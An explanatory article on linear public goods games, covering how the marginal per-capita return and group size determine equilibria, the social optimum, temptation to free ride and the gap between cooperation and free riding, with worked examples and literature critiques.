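# Linear public goods games: how the return on contributions sets the gap between full cooperation and free riding

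## The game, its payoffs and its terms

In a linear public goods game, each member of a group receives some tokens and chooses how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. Every member then receives the same fixed amount for each token in the pool, no matter who put it there. Economists, psychologists and evolutionary biologists use the game to study when individuals will give something up for a benefit that others share.

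The name comes from the economic idea of a public good. Andreoni describes such a good in *Experiments on Linear Public Goods Games* as one where a person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and where keeping people from using it is impossible or far too expensive. Street lighting is a common example. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the good without paying for it. Free riding is hard to study with real public goods because an observer cannot see how much each person values them. A resident who pays nothing towards street lights may be free riding, or may simply not want the lights. Tokens remove this ambiguity because the experimenter sets what a contribution costs and yields.

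### One game in numbers

Suppose four players each have an endowment of 20 tokens. A kept token is worth 1 to its owner, and a token contributed to the pool is worth 0.5 to each of the four players, including the contributor. The marginal per-capita return (MPCR), written m, is the value each player receives from one more token in the pool, divided by the value of a kept token. In this example, m is 0.5.

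If player i contributes gᵢ tokens out of an endowment e, and the group has n members, then

payoff of player i = e − gᵢ + m × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

The first two terms are the tokens the player kept. The last term is the player's income from the pool, and it is the same for everybody. With e = 20, n = 4 and m = 0.5, and with each player contributing either everything or nothing, the formula gives these earnings:

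| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 140 |
| 4 | 40 | – | 160 |

If nobody contributes, each player keeps the original 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and pays 40 to each player. A lone free rider does better still, keeping 20 tokens and receiving half of the 60 the others contribute, for a total of 50. A lone contributor does worst, putting in 20 tokens and getting 10 back, while the other three each end up with 30 without contributing.

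### Dominant strategy, Nash equilibrium and social optimum

A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good for a player as any alternative, whatever the other players do, and strictly dominant if it is always better. A non-contributor who starts contributing moves down a row in the table and also across a column, because the group now has one more contributor. The player's earnings fall from 20 to 10 if nobody else contributes, from 30 to 20 if one other player does, from 40 to 30 if two do, and from 50 to 40 if all three do. The loss is always 10 because the player gets back only 0.5 for each token contributed, whatever the others do. Contributing nothing is therefore strictly dominant for someone who plays once and cares only about their own tokens.

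A Nash equilibrium is a weaker notion. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, define it as a combination of choices in which no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. Universal free riding is an equilibrium because a player who alone begins to contribute everything drops from 20 to 10. It is the only one, because in any other outcome someone has contributed at least one token and could gain 0.5 by taking it back. When everyone contributes everything, for example, a player who alone withdraws all their tokens rises from 40 to 50.

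In this game, unlike many others, a selfish player does best by keeping their tokens, whatever they expect the other players to do. A selfish player who is certain that the other three will contribute everything has the same reason to keep the tokens as one who expects them to contribute nothing. Expecting others to contribute therefore cannot, by itself, explain why a selfish player would contribute in a single round.

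The social optimum is the outcome with the highest total earnings. Each contributed token pays out 4 × 0.5 = 2 across the group and costs its owner 1, so it adds 1 to the total. The group therefore earns 80 plus the number of tokens in the pool. It earns the maximum of 160 when everyone contributes everything, and 80 when all players follow their self-interest and contribute nothing.

Some authors call this outcome the "Pareto optimum". *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) uses the term explicitly for the outcome with the highest group earnings. Under the usual, looser definition, an outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The outcome with a lone free rider also meets that definition, even though the group's total is only 140, because any other combination of choices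 would give the free rider less than 50. Ranking outcomes by their total avoids the ambiguity.

### Multiplier and per-person return

There is a second common way to describe the same pool. The experimenter multiplies all contributions by some factor r and then divides the result equally among the players. In the four-player example the experimenter would double the pool and split it four ways, which pays each player 2/4 = 0.5 per token. In general

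r = n × m, and m = r / n.

Two recent works on language models contain this game, one in each wording. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), four players have $20 each and the pool doubles. If all four give half, each ends with $30, and if one of them gives nothing instead, that player ends with $35. The instructions in *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tests for such models, describe a player and three others with $20 each and a "50% return rate". A player who gives $12 when the group's contributions total $20 keeps $8 and receives $10, ending with $18. The two games are identical, though someone who saw only the figures "2" and "50%" might think the first was much more generous.

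When a source gives both the multiplier and the group size, the MPCR is the multiplier divided by the group size. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) uses data from groups of four with a multiplier of 1.6, so the MPCR is 0.4. In *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, Van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020) ran groups of three with twelve multipliers between 1.1 and 2.5, giving MPCRs from 0.367 to 0.833. They note that they could have covered roughly the same range by fixing the multiplier at 2.5 and varying the group size from three to seven.

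You can tell little about a player's incentives from the multiplier alone, because it measures what the whole group gains from a contributed token, while the MPCR measures what the contributor gets back. Isaac and colleagues ran groups of 4 with an MPCR of 0.30 and groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.03. Both have a multiplier of 1.2, so a contributed token creates the same total benefit in each, but the contributor gets back 30% of the token's value in the small group and 3% in the large one. They also ran groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.30, where the contributor again gets back 30% even though the multiplier is 30.

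Names for the multiplier vary. Apt and Schäfer use "public good multiplier". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use both "multiplication factor" and "investment return" in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* uses "productivity factor" for a multiplier that may differ from player to player. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* uses "total return to cooperation" for r and keeps the term MPCR for the per-person figure. These differences cause no trouble as long as nobody calls the multiplier the MPCR.

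In *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (*Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, 2024), Hauert and McAvoy describe contributions as "multiplied by a factor r, representing the marginal per capita return", and then divide the product by the number of players, n. The abstract also puts "marginal per capita return" in brackets after "multiplication factor". As experimenters define the term, the marginal per capita return (MPCR) of this game is r/n. The paper's payoff formulas are correct and its results do not depend on the label, but a reader who carries an MPCR value from one literature to the other without converting it can be wrong by a factor of n.

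Entering the 0.5 from the four-player example as r in Hauert and McAvoy's formula would mistakenly halve the pool before the players share it. Each token would then return 0.125 to each player, and universal contribution would leave everyone with 10 tokens instead of 40. There would be no social dilemma, because contributing would make the group worse off as well as the contributor. The opposite mistake is to read their r = 2 as a per-person return. Each contributor would then get back 2 tokens for every token given, so even a selfish player would contribute everything.

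Hauert and McAvoy make a second slip in the same passage when they argue that for r > 1 free riding is dominant because free riders always earn more than the contributors in their group. Free riders do earn more at any multiplier, since everyone draws the same income from the pool and only the contributors have paid. But dominance depends on how one player's earnings change when that player switches, and they compare two players within one row of the table. If the multiplier in the four-player game is 6, then m = 1.5. When three players contribute everything, the fourth earns 110 by free riding while the others earn 90. If the fourth had also contributed, all four would have earned 120, so free riding is the worse choice. The claim of dominance needs r < n in addition to r > 1. A page later, Hauert and McAvoy derive a condition for games whose multiplier varies with the number of contributors.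 That condition is based on the right comparison and reduces to r < n when the multiplier is constant.

### Where the design came from

The game was developed in a series of experiments by the sociologist Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames at the University of Wisconsin. *Economists free ride, does anyone else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reviews eleven of them. They tested the free-rider hypothesis, which they thought was widely accepted more because of theoretical argument and everyday examples than because of rigorous tests. They distinguished a weak version, in which groups will provide less of a public good than would be best for them, from a strong version, in which they will provide virtually none.

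In the basic experiment, high school students in Madison received 225 tokens each, studied instructions sent by post, and made their decision by telephone. Each token in an "individual exchange" earned its owner one cent, while each token in a "group exchange" earned about 2.2 cents, split equally among the group's members. Marwell and Ames told the students that their group had 80 members, although only 32 people took part. Dividing 2.2 cents among 80 people gives each person 0.0275 cents, so the MPCR was 0.0275, very low by the standards of later work.

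The students' payoff table produces the same four outcomes as the example above. A student would earn $2.25 if nobody invested in the group exchange and $4.95 if everybody invested everything. A lone free rider would earn $6.65. A lone contributor of all 225 tokens would earn nothing, because the group exchange paid out in steps and the first payment required 2,000 tokens.

Because of those steps, the game was linear only on average. Each further 2,000 tokens raised everyone's payment by 55 cents, so a student whose last few tokens carried the total over a boundary would have profited from giving them. Strictly speaking, then, contributing nothing was not a dominant strategy. Marwell and Ames chose the steps because students in trial runs understood them better and did not try to predict other people's investments precisely enough to exploit a boundary.

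Neither researcher had trained as an economist, and they checked their understanding of the theory by sending a version of the experiment to six economists and a sociologist and asking what theory predicted. In this version, the group exchange paid very little until investment passed a threshold. Six of the seven gave predictions, and five of those agreed that theory supported the strong hypothesis.

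Economists then turned the design into a standard laboratory procedure, the voluntary contributions mechanism. In its mature form, described by Isaac and colleagues, players divide their tokens between a private account and a group account in each of ten rounds, and cannot carry tokens over to the next round. Before each new round, they learn their own earnings from the last one and the total in the group account. The group account can pay according to any formula, and the game is linear when each additional token adds the same amount. Hauert and McAvoy think that linear public goods are probably the exception in nature, where returns often diminish or accelerate as contributions grow.

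Isaac and colleagues define the MPCR as the benefit to a player of moving one token from the private account to the group account, divided by the cost of moving it. Because it is a ratio, it does not depend on the size of the stakes. It stayed the same when Marwell and Ames doubled all payments in one experiment and multiplied them by five in another. Raising only the value of a kept token would have lowered it. In the four-player game, for example, raising that value from 1 to 2 would cut m from 0.5 to 0.25.

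The MPCR dates from 1984, when the economists Isaac, Walker and Thomas tried to explain why earlier experiments had found such different amounts of free riding. They suspected both group size and the strength of the private incentive. The two are easy to confuse, because adding members to a group with a fixed multiplier also shrinks each member's return. To vary each separately, they ran groups of 4 and of 10, each at an MPCR of 0.3 and of 0.75. The corresponding multipliers were 1.2 and 3 for the small groups, and 3 and 7.5 for the large ones. Of the two factors, only the return had a striking effect on contributions.

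## How the return decides the equilibrium and the optimum

A selfish player decides whether to move one more token into the pool by how it would change their own earnings, while the best choice for the group depends on how it would change the group's total earnings. Both changes depend on the return m, but in different ways.

The contributor gives up a token worth 1 and receives m from the pool, so

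change in the contributor's earnings = m − 1.

For the group, add up the earnings of all n players. They start with ne tokens between them, and if they contribute G tokens in total, the pool pays out nmG. Together they earn ne − G + nmG, which is ne + (nm − 1)G, so

change in the group's total = nm − 1.

Neither expression depends on how much anyone contributes. Each token a player gives therefore has the same effect, regardless of how many that player has already given or what the others do. A player who gains by giving one token should give them all, and a player who loses by it should give none. So whenever m differs from 1, each player has a strictly dominant strategy, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

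The contributor gains if the multiplier r, which equals nm, is greater than n, and the group gains if r is greater than 1.

### Three ranges and two boundaries

For four players with 20 tokens each, the second expression changes sign at m = 0.25 and the first at m = 1.

| m | Contributor's change per token | Group's change per token | Equilibrium | Highest total | Each earns if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
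| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | nobody contributes | nobody contributes | 16 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | nobody contributes | every outcome | 20 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | nobody contributes | all contribute | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | +3 | every outcome | all contribute | 80 |
| 1.2 | +0.2 | +3.8 | all contribute | all contribute | 96 |

When the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is below 1/n, each contribution reduces the group's total payoff, so a selfish player keeps everything, which is also best for the group. When it is above 1, a selfish player contributes everything, which is again best for the group, and anyone who holds tokens back earns less. Self-interest and the group's interest conflict only between these two values. *Pareto meets Olson* (Pickhardt, 2011) gives 1/n < MPCR < 1 as the condition for a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although both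 would gain if both cooperated.

The upper end of this dilemma range is always 1, but the lower end falls as the group grows. In a group of 80, the lower end is 1/80, or 0.0125. Marwell and Ames's return of 0.0275 was above that, so their students faced a dilemma even though the return was small.

At m = 1/n, contributing only transfers money from the contributor to the other players. With four players and a return of 0.25, the contributor loses 0.75 for each token contributed, and the other three gain 0.25 each. The total stays at 80 however much they contribute, but a selfish player still prefers to keep the tokens.

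At m = 1, a contributor gets the whole token back, and each of the other players gains one as well. A selfish player is indifferent between contributing and keeping the token, so no one can gain by changing their choice, and every outcome is an equilibrium, from universal free riding to full contribution. Apt and Schäfer allow the multiplier to equal the group size and still describe the free-riding equilibrium as unique. It is unique for every smaller multiplier, but not when the multiplier equals the group size.

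Inside the dilemma range, full contribution is the social optimum, but it is not an equilibrium for self-interested players in a single round. Some people loosely call it the "cooperative equilibrium", although any player could earn more by contributing less while the others still contribute fully. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* uses the phrase in a technical sense, for a formal prediction of how much people will contribute, which rises with group size. Apt and Schäfer describe a solution concept of this kind, which Capraro proposed in 2013, as a Nash equilibrium of a transformed game. It need not be an equilibrium of the original game. Full contribution can become an equilibrium if players care about one another's earnings, or if they play repeatedly with no known end.

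Ye, Zino and Cao's *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), a tutorial on models of collective behaviour, describes selfish players who revise their choices over time, each picking whatever pays best given what the others are currently doing. In the dilemma range, they always end up with nobody contributing, even if they all began as contributors, because each player who revises stops contributing and never has a reason to resume.

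Ye and colleagues contrast this with coordination games, in which people earn more by doing what their neighbours do. In those games, a small committed minority can lead a whole population to adopt a new habit, and publicity about a growing trend can help. Neither would change how selfish players act in a linear public goods game, because they keep their tokens whatever the others do.

### A known number of rounds

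Most experiments last about ten rounds, but this repetition gives a selfish player no reason to contribute early on to encourage the others if everyone knows when the game will end and knows that everyone else is selfish too. This follows from backward induction, which means working out the last round first.

Suppose the game has ten rounds and m is 0.5. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so the players face the single-round game and contribute nothing, whatever happened before. In round nine, they know that nothing they do can change round ten. They would lose 0.5 on each token they contributed and gain nothing later, so they contribute nothing in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

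Threats cannot stop selfish players from free riding in a ten-round game. The worst the others can do to a player who stops contributing is to contribute nothing themselves, and a selfish player expects that in round ten anyway. This threat therefore cannot deter free riding in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. Isaac and colleagues therefore treat complete free riding in every round as the only equilibrium of their ten-round games.

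They also tested whether the length of the game affects contributions, using groups of ten with a return of 0.30. They told the players in writing which choices would earn the most and the least, for an individual and for the group. In two 40-round experiments, average contributions began at 57.5% of the tokens and fell to 6.8% by the last round. In one 60-round experiment, they fell from 51% to 19.2%. Contributions fell faster in shorter games, and by rounds eight to ten they had dropped further in a ten-round game than in a longer one.

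Backward induction predicts zero contributions in every round, however long the game. Three long experiments are too few to say much about the exact rate of decline, but inexperience is a poor explanation for the contributions, because the people in the 60-round game had already played one of the 40-round games. They seem to have cared how many rounds were left, which would not matter to selfish players reasoning backwards.

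### Pareto efficiency is a weaker standard

In the four-player game, the outcome with one free rider is Pareto-efficient, although the total payoff is 140 instead of 160. How many free riders can a group have before the outcome stops being Pareto-efficient?

Suppose k players are holding tokens back and all the others have contributed everything. If each of the k players adds one token, each gives up 1 and receives km. When km is greater than 1, every player gains, so the original outcome was inefficient. When km is exactly 1, the k players break even and the others gain, so the original outcome was also inefficient.

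When km is less than 1, no such improvement exists. The full contributors have nothing left to add, so any increase in the pool must come from the k players, who would lose as a group. Shrinking the pool in the dilemma range lowers the total payoff, so someone must lose. An outcome in the dilemma range is therefore Pareto-efficient exactly when k is less than 1/m.

With a return of 0.5, a group can have only one such player. If two of the four free ride, they earn 40 each and the contributors earn 20. Full contribution would raise the contributors to 40 and leave the free riders at 40. With a return of 0.4, two players can hold back. Two can also hold back in Pickhardt's examples, where each player has two tokens. Three players there can produce 27 outcomes, 19 of them efficient, and five can produce 243, only 51 of them efficient.

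The number of players who can hold back depends on the return, not on the size of the group. *Pareto-optimality in linear public goods games* (Hokamp and Pickhardt, 2011) establishes this result more generally. Pickhardt uses it to support the economist Mancur Olson's 1960s argument that larger groups fall further short of providing the best amount of a shared good. Pickhardt reasons that if players find efficient outcomes easier to accept and maintain, small groups have an advantage, because a larger share of their possible outcomes is efficient and a smaller share of their members has to contribute fully.

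This argument is weak because Pareto efficiency is a poor measure of how well a group is doing. In Pickhardt's three-player game, the outcome with one contributor and two free riders is efficient. The total payoff is 6.4, compared with 6 if nobody contributes and 7.2 if everybody does, so the group achieves a third of the possible gain. With 100 players and the same return and endowment, an outcome with three free riders is inefficient, because even the free riders would earn more under full contribution (80 each instead of 79.6). Yet the group achieves 97% of the possible gain.

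The case is even starker in Isaac and colleagues' groups of 40, with a return of 0.03 and 50 tokens each, where 33 people could free ride without making the outcome Pareto inefficient. With only seven contributors, each free rider would earn 60.5, slightly more than the 60 that everyone would get from full contribution, while each contributor would earn 10.5. Most people would call this a failure to cooperate, and the group would achieve only 17.5% of the possible gain in total earnings.

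### Unequal returns

So far every player has received the same return. Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, set out the conditions that apply when returns differ. A player should contribute everything if their own return is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. Full contribution gives the highest total payoff if all the players' returns add up to more than 1.

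Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and their returns are 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Only the first player contributes in equilibrium, so the pool holds 20 tokens. The first player earns 24 from the pool, and each of the others earns 8 from it and keeps their own 20. Total earnings are 24 + 3 × 28 = 108. The returns add up to 2.4, so every token contributed adds 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 to the total, no matter who gives it. If everyone contributes all their tokens, the first player earns 96 and the others earn 32 each, for a total of 192.

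Applying the ordinary rule to the average return, 0.6, gives the right optimum but the wrong equilibrium, because one player contributes even though the average is below 1. That player earns 24, less than the 28 each of the three free riders earns, but contributing is still the selfish choice because keeping the tokens would have earned the player only 20.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. Reuben and Riedl created such groups in the laboratory, with three players, 20 tokens each and returns of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. In equilibrium all three earn 30. If everyone contributes everything, the player with the high return earns 90 and the other two still earn 30 each. Only one player gains from full cooperation, so the other two would have no reason to agree to it, even if the agreement were binding.

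Reuben and Riedl compared these groups with ordinary ones, in which all three players had a return of 0.5. The privileged groups contributed more, but still far less than their full endowments. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round, privileged groups contributed no more than ordinary ones.

Players can also differ in how much their contributions produce. In *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026), each player's contribution has its own multiplier and the proceeds are shared equally. A player has an incentive to contribute exactly when their multiplier exceeds the group size. The group gains from a player's token if that player's multiplier exceeds 1, so whether contributing helps the group has to be checked separately for each player. If returns differ only in how much people value the pool, one check applies to everyone's tokens.

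### Returns that depend on the number of contributors

Hauert and McAvoy let the multiplier vary with the number of contributors, r(k), in a game where each player gives either a fixed amount or nothing. A new contributor then brings in more than their own tokens, because their arrival also changes the multiplier on everybody else's. If k others are contributing, joining them pays when

(k + 1) × r(k + 1) − k × r(k) > n.

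The left-hand side is the group's return per token from the extra contribution. With a constant multiplier, it equals r. The group gains whenever the left-hand side is greater than 1. Both tests from the linear game still apply, but their results can now change with k.

Suppose four players each have 20 tokens to keep or contribute. In one game the multiplier rises with the number of contributors, from 1 to 2, 3 and 4. In another it falls, from 4.8 to 4.2, 3.6 and 3. A player's earnings are as follows:

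| Other contributors | Rising multiplier: keep | Rising multiplier: contribute | Falling multiplier: keep | Falling multiplier: contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 24 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 44 | 42 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | 62 | 54 |
| 3 | 65 | 80 | 74 | 60 |

With the rising multiplier, contributing pays if at least two others contribute. Universal free riding and full contribution are both equilibria, so a selfish player's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. A player who withdraws from full contribution drops from 80 to 65, because withdrawing also lowers the multiplier on the others' contributions. Players therefore have a strict reason to keep contributing, even though the multiplier never exceeds the group size. Dividing its value under full contribution, 4, by the four players gives a return of 1, which would leave them no strict reason to contribute if the multiplier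 were fixed.

With the falling multiplier, a player earns more by contributing only if nobody else contributes, so neither universal free riding nor full contribution is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, one player contributes and earns 24, while the other three keep their tokens and earn 44 each. Full contribution would still give the highest total earnings, 240 compared with 156 in equilibrium.

*Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* reaches the same split with a different formula, in which each extra contributor produces δ times as much as the one before. In a linear game δ is 1, and full contribution becomes an equilibrium at the same point where universal free riding stops being one, when a contribution's benefit is n times its cost. For any other δ, the two changes happen at different points. With four players and a δ of 1.2, full contribution becomes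 an equilibrium once the benefit from the first contribution is about 2.3 times its cost, while universal free riding remains one until the ratio reaches 4.

In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, inequality between players could raise a group's total earnings when returns were linear, but lowered them when returns depended on a threshold.

### Evolving populations

Evolutionary biologists use the same game without assuming that players calculate their best choice. Individuals are either contributors or free riders, and they meet in random groups of n. The type that earns more on average spreads through reproduction or imitation.

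In a very large population, the result again depends on whether r is less than or greater than n. Contributors and free riders can expect the same mix of other players in their groups, so their average earnings differ only because of their own choices. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) gives the net cost of contributing an amount c as c(1 − r/n). This cost is positive when r is less than n, so contributors die out, but they earn more and take over when r is greater than n. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) gives the same threshold for rational players, who invest above it and not below it.

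When r exceeds n, contributors earn more on average than free riders, even though free riders always earn more than the contributors in their own group. Hauert and McAvoy explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the overall average. A contributor's group always contains at least one contributor, and some contributors are in groups with no free riders. At this return, these advantages more than make up for earning less than the free riders in mixed groups.

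In a small population, companions are no longer quite the same for both types. If ten of 100 individuals are contributors, each contributor has nine others to meet, while each free rider has ten. Wang and colleagues give the threshold for a population of N as

r > n(N − 1)/(N − n).

For groups of five in a population of 100, the multiplier has to exceed 5.21 instead of 5. In a population of ten it has to exceed 9.

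If the group is the entire population, no multiplier is high enough for evolution to favor contributing. In the earlier four-player game with a multiplier of 6, a lone free rider earns 110 and the contributors 90, though the free rider would have earned 120 by contributing. If those four are the whole population, free riding still spreads, because evolution depends on relative earnings. Hauert and McAvoy call withholding in this situation an act of spite, since it lowers the free rider's earnings and lowers everyone else's even more.

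When the multiplier varies, the results are mixed again, as in the previous examples. With the rising multiplier, Hauert and McAvoy's equations imply that contributors take over a large population if they start as more than half of it and disappear if they start as less. With the falling multiplier, the population settles at about 22% contributors.

Wang and colleagues find a simpler rule for finite populations in which earnings only slightly affect who imitates whom and new types rarely appear. Such a population spends nearly all its time with everyone contributing or everyone free riding. Which state is more common depends only on the multiplier when everyone contributes. Full contribution is more common if that multiplier exceeds the same threshold that a constant multiplier would have to exceed.

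The other values drop out because, with such weak selection, the outcome depends on the average gain from one more contributor, taken over all possible numbers of existing contributors, and most of the terms in that average cancel. In the rising game, the successive gains are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which average 4, the multiplier under full contribution. In the falling game, they are 4.8, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2, which average 3. Since the threshold for groups of four is always above 4 in a finite population, free riders are more common than contributors in both games.

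## The size of the gap and the strength of the temptation

In the dilemma range, selfish players all keep their tokens, although each would earn more if everyone contributed. The difference in earnings depends on both the return and group size. A player's gain from free riding when everyone else contributes depends on the return but not on group size.

In equilibrium, each player has e tokens. If everyone contributes everything, the pool holds ne tokens and each player receives m for every one of them, which comes to nme. The gap per player is therefore

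gap = nme − e = e(nm − 1).

With n = 4 players, 20 tokens each and a return of m = 0.5, each player earns 40 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if no one contributes, so the gap is 20 × (nm − 1) = 20 tokens. If every player contributes g tokens, each earns g(nm − 1) more than in equilibrium, so a group whose members all give half their tokens gets half the possible gain.

Now suppose that everyone is contributing everything and one player withdraws. That player has e tokens again, and still receives m for each of the (n − 1)e tokens that the others contribute. Full cooperation paid nme, so the player gains

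temptation = e + m(n − 1)e − nme = e(1 − m).

The temptation is the private cost of contributing one token, 1 − m, multiplied by the endowment. In the example it is 10 tokens, the difference between 50 and 40.

### Changing the return or the group size

A higher return widens the gap and weakens the temptation. In the four-player game, each increase of 0.1 in m adds 8 tokens to the gap and reduces the temptation by 2. At a return of 0.3, a player gains 4 tokens from full cooperation and could gain another 14 by being the only one to free ride. At 0.75, the figures are 40 and 5. The gap and the temptation are equal when m is 2/(n + 1), which is 0.4 for four players.

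People can therefore mean opposite things when they call one dilemma more severe than another. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) write that the cooperation problem becomes more severe as the return falls, because a contributor loses more on each token. But a lower return also reduces what the group loses by failing to cooperate.

Suppose an outsider wants to pay four selfish players to contribute. The payment to each player must exceed that player's private cost. At a return of 0.3, the outsider must offer each player slightly more than 14 tokens, and the pool then adds only 4 tokens to what each player started with. At a return of 0.75, the outsider must offer each player slightly more than 5 tokens, and the pool adds 40.

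Adding members at a fixed return widens the gap and leaves the temptation as it was. Adding members at a fixed multiplier does the reverse: the gap stays the same, but the return falls and the temptation grows. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* includes an online experiment that used both methods. Each participant had 20 tokens and belonged to a group of 4, 20 or 40. In the larger groups, the researchers kept either the return at 0.4 or the multiplier at 1.6, which gives these gaps and temptations in tokens per player:

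| Group size | Gap, return fixed at 0.4 | Temptation, return fixed at 0.4 | Gap, multiplier fixed at 1.6 | Temptation, multiplier fixed at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 140 | 12 | 12 | 18.4 |
| 40 | 300 | 12 | 12 | 19.2 |

*Dilemma of Dilemmas* points out that when the group grows, an experimenter can hold constant either the multiplier and the earnings from full cooperation or the MPCR and the temptation to free ride, but not both. A finding about the effect of group size is therefore also a finding about a stronger temptation if the multiplier was held constant, or about a larger gap if the MPCR was.

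### The jump at a return of 1

In the four-player game, the gap approaches 60 tokens per player as the return rises toward 1, then drops to zero once the return exceeds 1. At m = 0.99, each player would earn 79.2 tokens under full contribution but earns 20 in equilibrium, a gap of 59.2. At m = 1.01, selfish players contribute everything and earn 80.8 each, the most they can earn, so there is no gap.

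Earnings at the social optimum hardly change between these two returns, but equilibrium earnings rise from 20 to 80.8. This is because a selfish player considers only whether the private cost of contributing is positive or negative, not how large it is.

When the return is exactly 1, every outcome is an equilibrium, so the gap can be anything from 0 to 60, depending on which equilibrium the players reach. At the lower end of the dilemma range, m = 1/n, the gap is zero because full contribution and universal free riding give everyone the same earnings. It grows steadily from there as the return rises, with no sudden jump.

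The jump is e(n − 1) tokens per player, so it grows with group size. With 100 players and 20 tokens each, it is 1,980 tokens.

The gap is thus widest where a selfish player has the least reason to free ride. At a return of 0.99, theory predicts that four players will each forgo 59.2 tokens because any one of them could save 0.2 tokens by contributing nothing. The prediction is correct for players who care only about their own tokens, but a player who valued contributing everything at even a quarter of a token would contribute everything.

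### The gains in the 1994 experiments

Isaac and colleagues calculated the gap for their own groups, under the name "gains from cooperation". Each player had 50 tokens per round and a kept token was worth one cent, so the gap in cents is 50 × (nm − 1). Their figures, per player and per round, are:

| Group size | Gap at m = 0.30 | Gap at m = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 10 | $1.00 | $3.25 |
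| 40 | $5.50 | $14.50 |
| 100 | $14.50 | $37.00 |

All eight values match the formula. For four players at a return of 0.30, the multiplier is 1.2, so the gap is 50 × (1.2 − 1) = 10 cents. For 100 players at a return of 0.75, the multiplier is 75, so the gap is 50 × (75 − 1) = 3,700 cents.

A player who backs out of full cooperation gains 35 cents at the lower return and 12.5 cents at the higher one, whatever the size of the group. This gain is the temptation. In a group of four with the lower return, it is three and a half times as much as full cooperation had added to the player's earnings. In a group of 100 with the same return, the temptation is still 35 cents, but full cooperation had added $14.50.

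Two of the gaps appear twice in the table because the gap depends only on the endowment and the multiplier. Four players at 0.75 and ten players at 0.30 both have a multiplier of 3 and a gap of $1.00, but a player who backs out gains 12.5 cents in the group of four and 35 cents in the group of ten. In the groups of 40 with a return of 0.03, the gap was 10 cents, as it was for four players at 0.30, but the temptation to back out was 48.5 cents.

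### Other ways to summarise the incentives

Researchers have also combined the group size and the return into single numbers.

The price of anarchy is the highest possible total earnings divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the dilemma range, this is nme/e = nm, so the price of anarchy equals the multiplier. A value of 2 means that selfish players earn half of what they could have. Because it is a ratio, it changes when players receive money unrelated to the game. If each of the four players also gets a participation fee of 20 tokens, each ends up with 60 instead of 40 under full cooperation, and 40 instead of 20 under free riding. The price of anarchy falls from 2 to 1.5, but the gap is still 20.

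The cost-to-benefit ratio, q, compares what a contributor loses with what everyone else gains:

q = (1 − m) / (m(n − 1)).

In the example, a player who switches from full cooperation to free riding gains 10 tokens, and the other three lose 10 each, so q is 10/30, or 0.33. q is 1 at the lowest return in the dilemma range and falls to 0 as the return approaches 1.

Isaac and colleagues derived the same expression by asking how much the others would have to contribute for a contributor to end up no worse off than under universal free riding. Someone who gives one token loses 1 − m and receives m for each token from the others, so the others must give (1 − m)/m tokens in total. Dividing by the n − 1 other players gives q. At a return of 0.30, the others must average 0.26 tokens for each token the contributor gives if there are ten players, and 0.78 if there are four. (The published figure for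 four players at a return of 0.75 is 0.112, but it should be 0.111.) The ratio also matters in repeated games, where a condition in *Social dilemmas among unequals* reduces to q if all players have the same endowment and productivity.

A different measure, the MPCR distance, comes from Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2014), in *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments*. They define it as

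d = m − 1/n,

which is how far the return lies above the lowest value at which contributing helps the group. It is closely related to the gap. One contributed token adds nm − 1 to the group's total, and dividing that by the n members gives m − 1/n each. Full contribution puts ne tokens into the pool, so the gap per player is ne times d, and

d = gap / (ne).

In the example, d = 20/(4 × 20) = 0.25. If the return is fixed, the gap grows without limit as members join, but d never exceeds m. At a return of 0.30, increasing the group from 4 to 100 players makes the gap 145 times as large and raises d from 0.05 to 0.29.

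Weimann and colleagues propose d as a measure of how obvious the benefit of cooperation is. When d is large, they argue, players can see that cooperating pays and can be confident that the others see it too. This hypothesis is about what players perceive, which may depend on how the experimenter words the game. For example, d is 0.003 for sixty players with a return of 0.02, and 0.05 for four players with a return of 0.30. But an experimenter who described both games by their multiplier would tell both groups that the pool grows by a factor of 1.2.

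If enough players cooperate, they each earn at least as much as they would under universal free riding, even if nobody else contributes. If k players contribute everything and the others nothing, each contributor earns kme. Under universal free riding each earns e, so k must be at least 1/m. With a return of 0.3, all four players are needed, because three contributors would earn only 18 each. With a return of 0.5 or 0.75, two are enough.

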